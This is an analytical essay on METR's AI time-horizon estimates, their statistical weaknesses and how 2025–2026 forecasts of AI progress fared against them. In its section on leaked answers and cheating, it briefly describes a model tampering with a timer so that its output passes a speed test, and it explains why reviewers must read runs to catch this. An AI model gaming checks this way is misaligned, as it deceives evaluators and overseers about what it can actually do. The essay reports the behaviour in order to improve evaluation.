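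In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the other 26 would take. It also retested some older models on the new set.

| Model | Version 1, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
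| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The new estimates mostly fall inside the old intervals, but the oldest model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A claim about time horizons therefore has to specify which version of the estimates it uses. "GPT-5's horizon is over three hours" is false on the first estimate and true on the second, although both intervals include three hours.

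METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Some of the difference is chance, since a model's results vary from run to run.

Version 1.1 also became too easy within a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR first put its horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the figure to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and puts more weight on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times of more than eight hours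 at least once. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment, where models are weaker, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them. A working week is about 40 hours, more than three times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 nine months earlier, although the two figures come from different sets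 of tasks.

Longer tasks create a problem that more funding for human timings wouldn't solve. Cotra points out that several programmers can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. But people can split a month-long project, and they nearly always split one that would take a single person years. Many long projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks, which METR's rule would count at the shorter length. If so, a model that can reliably do two-week tasks might work through projects of almost any size, and its horizon would jump without much change in its ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring the time a large team would need instead.

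### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's equation treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for a model. Researchers can check this assumption by estimating how hard the tasks are for models without using the human times.

*BRIDGE* (2026) did so for METR's tasks. It used an item response equation to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and only then compared the result with the human times. A linear fit to the logarithm of human time explained 81 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This is good evidence that long tasks are harder for models. But the tasks range from a few seconds to more than a day, and over such a wide range the fit can be good even if time predicts difficulty very weakly somewhere in the middle.

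Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch like that in October 2026. They took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces. They required only that difficulty never falls as human time rises. The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

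A more flexible curve always fits the data it was drawn from at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on data they hadn't used to fit it. They grouped related tasks into 79 families, set aside about a fifth of the families at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the tasks they had set aside. Both versions of their spline fit predicted better than a straight-line fit on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the straight line and the splines nearly agreed.

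The flat stretch therefore matters more for the history of the trend than for the newest results. By METR's figures, the horizon doubled about four times between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about three of those doublings were below 30 minutes. Anyone who compares that period with a later one to argue that progress has sped up or slowed down is comparing doublings of different sizes.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, *α* in the equation. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the researchers' corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore show ability on these tasks accurately, even if the minutes marked on its axis are wrong in places. That would make it more useful for judging whether models are improving steadily on METR's tasks than for judging what length of task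 a model can do, which is what made the time horizon appealing.

The reanalysis covers only software tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same line to continue for longer tasks, where the curve could flatten again or become steeper. They also cite work in which the time a task takes people predicted AI success poorly. METR found this for questions about videos, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found it in 2026 for a broad range of paid work.

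### Errors in the human times

Critics such as Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026, object to the human timings and to the tasks. The people METR times are not typical of those who do such work, because a majority attended one of the world's top 100 universities and they are unfamiliar with the project. METR acknowledges this unfamiliarity and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals know the background to their own work. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

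Other errors go in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. If three people finish a task in an hour and a fourth gives up after five hours, METR records one hour, though the typical time is probably longer.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) worked out how much such errors matter. METR's published intervals treat each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, times based on only a few people and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

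The horizons themselves were less certain. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14 per cent. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28, before counting any uncertainty about the model.

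Such an error can change the horizons so much without changing the doubling time because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to four in 14 months, doubling once every seven months. If people really need 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, the true horizons are 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings in 14 months.

This only works if the error is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, and asked METR for the data to check. If METR had done so, its times for hard tasks would be too short. In the example, an ordinary programmer might need eight hours for the tasks METR lists at four, so the horizon would have doubled three times in 14 months instead of twice. The guessed times are also a concern, because most of the longest tasks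 have guessed times and those tasks most affect the horizons of the newest models.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR also agrees with much of the complaint that its tasks are unrealistic. It says they are much "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. In the original study, models did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes for one kind of work and days for another.

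METR argues in its defence that the trend is similar in other fields, where the horizons it estimated were at different levels but also grew exponentially. If messy real work only divides the horizon by some constant, the doubling time is the same as for tidy tasks. A constant error in the human times would also leave the doubling time unchanged.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with data from two AI companies on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, METR's chart would imply horizons for current models 33 times as long as OpenAI observed in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google observed in its own. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because Naam converted the models' ECI scores into estimated horizons instead of using ones METR had measured, and any error in the conversion affects the ratios.

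Naam's other finding challenges METR's defence more seriously. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict, so the gap between tidy tasks and real work was widening during that period. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the matter, but it is the right comparison to make. If the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time will be accurate for METR's kind of task but misleading about work in general.

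Other evidence shows that the gap is large, but not whether it is growing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This test is harder than METR's because a result can pass an automatic check and still not be good enough to use.

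### How much of the exponential comes from the equation

Another objection is that the exponential curve is partly a product of METR's equation. At the 50 per cent point the log-odds are zero, so *α* = *β* log₂ *t*, and the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. If the slope *β* is 0.6, a model that gains 0.6 in log-odds on every task doubles its horizon, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Steady gains in *α* therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon. If the equation used minutes instead of their logarithm, the horizon would be *α*/*β*, and the same gains would appear as a straight line.

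This also helps explain how the ECI can rise in a nearly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. Both come from equations for log-odds, but Epoch AI reports the ability itself and METR converts it into minutes.

METR replies that it compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on its data from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That shows how the horizons have grown, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because METR had already used the logarithmic equation to calculate them. Nguyen and Fithian give a better answer, which is that release dates play no part in calculating a horizon, so the equation doesn't force newer models to score higher or to improve at a steady rate. It turns steady improvement into an exponential curve, but the steady improvement comes from the models' results. The data also support using the logarithm, since the difficulty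 of METR's tasks rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time.

It is harder to say what the minutes mean for capability. Gregory Lewis, who also disputed the equal steps of the ECI, illustrates this with two consecutive models. METR's corrected figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 minutes gained through all earlier progress. If minutes measured capability directly, AI would have improved more in the two and a half months between those releases than in its entire history before them.

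Hardly anyone believes that, mainly because the literal reading wrongly treats every minute as an equal amount of capability. Uncertainty in the measurements matters less. The intervals for the two models overlap, but both models attempted the same tasks, so their order is more certain than the overlap suggests. Reading ratios literally gives odd results too. Understanding AI calculates that GPT-5, at about three hours, could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, at about two seconds. That figure is the ratio of the human times, and difficulty need not grow in proportion to time.

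The usual response is to count doublings instead of minutes. There were about 1.3 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which sounds much more reasonable. But counting doublings gives up the true zero that made time attractive as a unit, because the logarithm of a horizon has no natural zero. It also requires each doubling to be an equal step in capability, which time alone can't show. To learn how much more capable a model must be to do a task that takes people twice as long, researchers need the models' own results. On METR's tasks, those results show very little difference between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty.

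## Fitting a trend and checking forecasts against it

A time horizon describes one model, so to find out how fast horizons are growing, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The vertical axis shows the logarithm of the horizon, so horizons that double at a constant rate form a straight line.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The line has the equation

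log₂ *H* = *a* + *b* × *t*

where *H* is the horizon in minutes, *t* is the release date in years, and the slope *b* is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time in months is 12 / *b*. A computer chooses *a* and *b* to make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible.

Five of the models that METR tested on version 1.1 of its tasks are enough for an example.

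| Model | Release | Horizon, minutes | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 5.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 8.3 |

The best-fitting line through these points rises by about 2.4 doublings a year, or one every five months. METR's fit, which includes more of the models released since 2023, gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161.

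The slope depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost two years before the others. Without it, the other four models give a doubling time of about four months. The doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also depends on the starting date. It is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Whether or not the recent speed-up is real, a forecaster has to pick one of these rates. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* asks when models will manage a month of work, which it counts as 167 hours. That is about five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5. Models would get there in February 2027 at 89 days per doubling, and in July 2028 at 196 days.

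### Why a forecast needs a band

A line gives a single number for each date, and no real model will match it exactly. A forecast therefore needs a *prediction band*, the range in which the next result should fall with a stated probability.

People sometimes use the interval around the doubling time for this purpose. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days implies that horizons grow between 4.8 and 10.6 times in a year. But this covers only the uncertainty about the line, and individual models also scatter around the line. The usual formula for the standard error of a prediction includes both:

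*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)² / *S*)

Here *s* is the typical distance of a model from the line, *n* is the number of models, *t̄* is their average release date, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of their release dates from *t̄*. The 1 accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, and 1/*n* accounts for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope and grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

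For the five models in the table, *s* is about a third of a doubling. Extending their line to November 2026 gives 27 hours, with a standard error of about half a doubling. Because there are only five models, a 95 per cent band extends more than three standard errors each way, from about 9 hours to about 79. The best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week, by then, which falls inside the band, although that figure comes from a different set of tasks.

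A best horizon of 5 hours or 150 hours would have contradicted even a band this wide. But the band assumes that the points will keep scattering around the same straight line, so it doesn't allow for the line bending.

### Counting only record-setting models

METR fits its trend only to models that set a record when they came out, 17 of the 33 models in version 1 and 11 of the 14 in version 1.1. It leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a horizon of 39 minutes when o3 already had one of about 90, as commenters noted under tdo's post. This is reasonable for a claim about the best available AI, because developers also release small, cheap models, and a line through every model would partly reflect what developers chose to sell.

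Fitting the line only to records makes stagnation hard to see, because a record can't fall. If two years passed without a new record, the fit would gain no points and the line would keep its old slope. Someone checking for a plateau therefore has to compare the current record with the value the line predicts for today.

Models that set records also do so partly by luck. Suppose ten models are equally capable and chance typically moves each measured horizon up or down by half a doubling. The highest measurement will on average be about 1.7 times the true horizon. The same error every year would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But developers now release models more often, and luck inflates a record picked from ten models more than one picked from three, by about a third of a doubling in this example. That would make growth look slightly too fast, but METR's horizons have doubled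 nearly eight times since GPT-4, so luck can't explain much of the trend.

### How the seven-month doubling failed

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The rate for 2023 to 2025 alone was within 11 per cent of this. The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of about one hour.

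At one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. The trend therefore predicted a horizon of a little over three hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of about twelve hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The prediction is below the whole interval. Growing from one hour to twelve in a year requires a doubling every 3.3 months, and reaching even 5.3 hours requires one every five months.

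The old rate was too slow to predict Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon, but the prediction has a margin of error too. METR's interval for the original doubling time ran from 162 to 223 days, and the fast end gives a prediction of 4.8 hours instead of 3.3. If Opus 4.6 was also a third of a doubling above the trend line, the prediction would just reach the low end of METR's interval for the model's horizon. So the old rate could still be right, but only if it was at the fast end of its range, Opus 4.6 was unusually good for its date, and METR overestimated its horizon by a factor of two.

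The tasks had also changed. The seven-month rate came from the original 170 tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on the newer set of 228, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer than on the original set. If the new tasks raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by the same percentage, its horizon on the original tasks would have been nearly eight hours, still more than twice the prediction.

The original tasks could hardly have refuted the old rate because so few of them were long. That rate implied a time horizon of about 2.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR measured 4.8 hours on those tasks, but the confidence interval ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, which includes the prediction. After METR added more long tasks, the interval started at 2.8 hours, above the corresponding prediction of 2.4 hours, so the data contradicted the old rate.

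Only the predicted rate was wrong. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update showed that growth was still exponential, doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Why a levelling-off is hard to exclude early

No quantity can double forever. People who expect progress to level off often have in mind a logistic curve, the S-shape that the ECI uses for test scores, but with time along the bottom. It starts out like an exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

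*L* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*rt*))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and *t* is the time since the curve passed the halfway point, so *t* is negative before then. Long before halfway, *e*^(−*rt*) is so large that adding 1 to it makes almost no difference, and the curve is nearly the same as the exponential *E* = *K* × *e*^(*rt*).

To see when they separate, divide one by the other. The result is *L* / *E* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*rt*)). The fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached is *f* = *L* / *K* = *e*^(*rt*) / (1 + *e*^(*rt*)). These two fractions add up to 1, so

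*L* = (1 − *f*) × *E*

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling is therefore below the matching exponential by exactly that fraction.

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Delay, if horizons double every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9 days |
| 10% | 10% | 18 days |
| 25% | 25% | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 4 months |

When a logistic curve first falls below an exponential, the gap is far smaller than the measurement error. The bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is 56 per cent below its central estimate, so that reading alone couldn't distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve halfway to its ceiling. A series of models gives a better test because some of the error averages out. But with a four-month doubling time, a logistic curve takes about 17 months to rise from 5 per cent of its ceiling to 50 per cent, and it stays less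 than 25 per cent below the exponential for the first ten of those months.

On METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that doesn't settle whether progress will level off. METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, which is too strong, since a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit just as well as an exponential. METR's better reason is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. If Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours were 5 per cent of the way up, the ceiling would be 240 hours, and if they were halfway up, it would be 24 hours. In February 2026 the data were consistent with both. By November models were finishing tasks of about 40 hours, which counts against a ceiling of 24 hours but not against one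 of 240. A claim that progress will level off can be refuted if it includes a ceiling or a date, but otherwise its defenders can always raise the ceiling.

More flexible curves have the opposite problem, since they can fit noise in the data. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* compares several fits using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. Two straight lines joined at a breakpoint scored better than a single line or a steadily bending curve, so the history looks more like one change of rate than continuous acceleration. This doesn't help much with forecasting the next change, because a breakpoint can be fitted only after the data have bent.

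A test scored in percentages has a ceiling that is known in advance. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of them (Latent.Space, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A forecaster expecting the score to double every seven months would have predicted about 20 per cent.

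An exponential would have been the wrong curve in any case. By the formula above, the exponential that matches a logistic curve early on reaches about 4,000 per cent when the logistic reaches 97.6 per cent. At 5 per cent, though, the two are almost the same, and someone looking at the scores in July 2025 couldn't have told how quickly they would climb. Tier 4 scores will be flat from now on, but only because almost no problems are left to solve.

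### Forecasters who expected fast progress

In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She thought the trend might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after the Claude Opus 4.6 result, she wrote that this forecast already looked much too conservative. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

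The reported working week is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. It may not be a fair test of either, because METR's newer tasks are more open-ended, while she was guessing about tasks like the older ones. She had also doubted that METR could create enough of those older-style tasks to measure the true figure. Still, the result suggests that she may have raised her forecast too much after one very uncertain measurement.

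At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought there were good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was then measured at 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days but slower than the pace he had thought possible. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to about 15 per cent, and forecast that the horizon would double every 170 days over the next two years.

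From GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes, that rate gives about 7.5 hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours were higher, but its interval included 7.5, so this result alone didn't refute the forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explained that he expects some models to be unusually large jumps, so he didn't make much of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beating his expectations. He raised his expectations when Claude Opus 4.6 beat them too. This is a sensible way to treat noisy results, so a forecaster should say in advance how many misses it would take to count against the forecast.

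Greenblatt has also tried to make other people's forecasts testable. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the phrase precisely enough to score the prediction. He gave the prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. He gave the company some credit for naming a date, but wished it had also said what to expect before then, so that people could check the forecast earlier.

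Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 erred in both directions. Their median forecast for the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year was 88 per cent, and the actual best was 81. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that many respondents went by how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend. Others had expected developers to avoid publicising high hacking scores.

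### The AI 2027 curve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research until that research produces superintelligence. One of the project's graphs showed 80 per cent time horizons growing faster than exponentially.

In August 2025 tdo pointed out that this curve reached four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes. tdo called this strong evidence against the curve. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied that the curve was a simplified version of their forecasting model. He accepted it was reasonable to judge them on the curve, but said GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the model's central path.

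The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the 80 per cent horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which turned out to contain an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model. The published curve was therefore about 50 per cent too fast, while the central path was almost exactly right. Publishing both figures was honest, but readers in April 2025 could see only the published curve, which failed. Across all its quantitative predictions, the project estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. During 2025, its members moved their AGI forecasts later.

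The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard from the same month, rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. But it rated another 13 as "emerging", a category that keeps predictions from being counted as wrong, and gave easy and hard predictions equal weight.

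By August the forecasters were looking for alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they called it a serviceable measure with huge weaknesses, because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from this that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead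 of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large contribution by November below 4 per cent. They responded by looking for faults in their forecasting model, and they now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

If METR's estimate is right, an outcome with a probability below 4 per cent is strong evidence against their old model. But the estimate itself is less secure. Before METR published the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. Comparing gains on an index also works only if each point represents an equal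 step, which is as doubtful here as it is for the ECI.

In the same month, Naam judged the scenario wildly optimistic. At 80 per cent reliability, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. Both verdicts could be right, because Lifland and his colleagues compared how much AI speeds up research, while Naam compared the length of real tasks that AI completes. "Ahead of *AI 2027*" is too vague to score unless the speaker says which of the scenario's numbers they mean.

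### Forecasters who expected a slowdown

Some sceptical claims contain little that can be checked. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes progress as slow and incremental, with moderate improvements from one leading model to the next. "Moderate" has no unit, so no measured gain could contradict it.

Commenters on tdo's post made riskier claims in 2025. One predicted that models would fall behind even the slower, seven-month trend before they could do tasks of 8 to 16 hours. That prediction failed, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026, when the trend was at about three. It was still a good prediction, because it specified the task length by which progress would slow and the trend that models would fall behind.

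In the autumn of 2025, METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, below GPT-5's. A commenter took this as support for an earlier prediction that growth would soon become S-shaped, but added that it was only one data point and might soon prove misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't Anthropic's largest model, and one model falling short of the record is weak evidence that records have stopped. The result did prove misleading, as METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes before the end of the year.

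*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, expected a slowdown because of limits on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers had been expanding it rapidly, but could no longer do so as quickly once it took up a large part of their computing budgets. The author's best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling in 2027. Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the prediction for that year looks wrong. The prediction for 2027 remains open until the end of that year.

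A reader of that forecast thought the slowdown had already begun. On the graph of horizons at 80 per cent success, growth seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its horizon at 50 per cent success had jumped. A forecast of a slowdown therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the date, or the same model can be evidence both for and against it.

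## When a result misses the trend: a false claim or a faulty test

When a result misses a trend, the forecaster can give up the claim or blame the test, since the prediction depended on both. Blaming the test is sometimes correct, because benchmarks run out of hard questions and METR has found mistakes in its own calculations. But if the forecaster blames the test after every miss, no result can refute the claim.

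### When a repair counts

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for such cases. Scientists may protect a theory from a bad result by changing an auxiliary assumption, but the change counts only if it leads to a new prediction they can test. If none of these predictions comes true, and the changes only explain away failures, scientists have reason to doubt the theory.

Astronomers made this kind of repair when they explained Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet. One of them, Urbain Le Verrier, calculated where the planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit was also reasonable because astronomers could look for it, but they didn't find it.

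The same rule applies to benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, since 2024. A sceptic could call this a plateau, and an optimist could reply that the test no longer separates good models. If the optimist is right, many of the questions that models still miss should be faulty, and about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions do contain errors. Models should also keep improving on harder tests. The best score on one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent in April 2026, so the optimist is right to blame MMLU.

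Lakatos set no time limit, and his friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a defender can therefore always ask for more time. A forecaster can avoid this by giving each repair a deadline:

1. Before the results come in, list the ways the test could go wrong and a check for each.
2. After a miss, compare its size with the margin of error, including the uncertainty in the measurement.
3. Run all the checks, and run them on results that confirm the claim too.
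4. If a check finds a fault, correct it for every model on the curve, not only for the one that missed.
5. If you suspect a fault that no check has confirmed, say what else it would imply and set a date for testing that.
6. If the corrected result still misses, or the repair's own prediction fails, give up the claim.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

As a test scored in percentages saturates, scores bunch below a ceiling and each one measures the model less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified calculation to estimate a model's ECI from its score on FrontierMath's hardest tier. A score of 50 per cent fixes the ECI to within about 0.75 points either way, but a score of 95 per cent fixes it only to within about 4. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, those margins correspond to three weeks and more than three months of progress.

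A time horizon has no maximum, so when models saturate the tasks, the interval around the estimate widens. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. That result would refute a forecast that horizons would stay below ten hours, but it can't show how fast they are growing. Estimates were already imprecise for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved its first estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

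### Leaked answers and cheating

If a model saw a test's answers during training, it should do better on the published tasks than on equally hard unpublished ones. METR checked for this in March 2026 by recalculating each model's horizon without the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public. For most models, the horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

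METR suspects that the drop, which looks like a leak, only shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimising something, and the model also did unusually well on other tasks of that kind, which memorised answers wouldn't explain.

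Cheating can raise a score without any leak. A model that has to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer instead. This doesn't show in the score, so someone has to read what the model did, as METR's reviewers do. If cheating explains a jump, the jump should disappear once reviewers fail the runs where the model cheated. They have to inspect on-trend models just as closely, because inspecting only the surprisingly high scores would flatten the curve wherever it rises.

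### The scoring rule and the computing budget

A result can also miss a forecast because the evaluator used a different scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

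The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent by that rule. The choice of rule matters just as much when measuring progress between two successive Claude models.

| What counts as success | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
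|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in 16 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A right answer on a single try | 85.7% | 93.4% | 7.7 |
| 16 right answers out of 16 | 49.7% | 73.7% | 24.0 |

Every row comes from the same answers, yet progress is zero, modest or dramatic depending on the rule.

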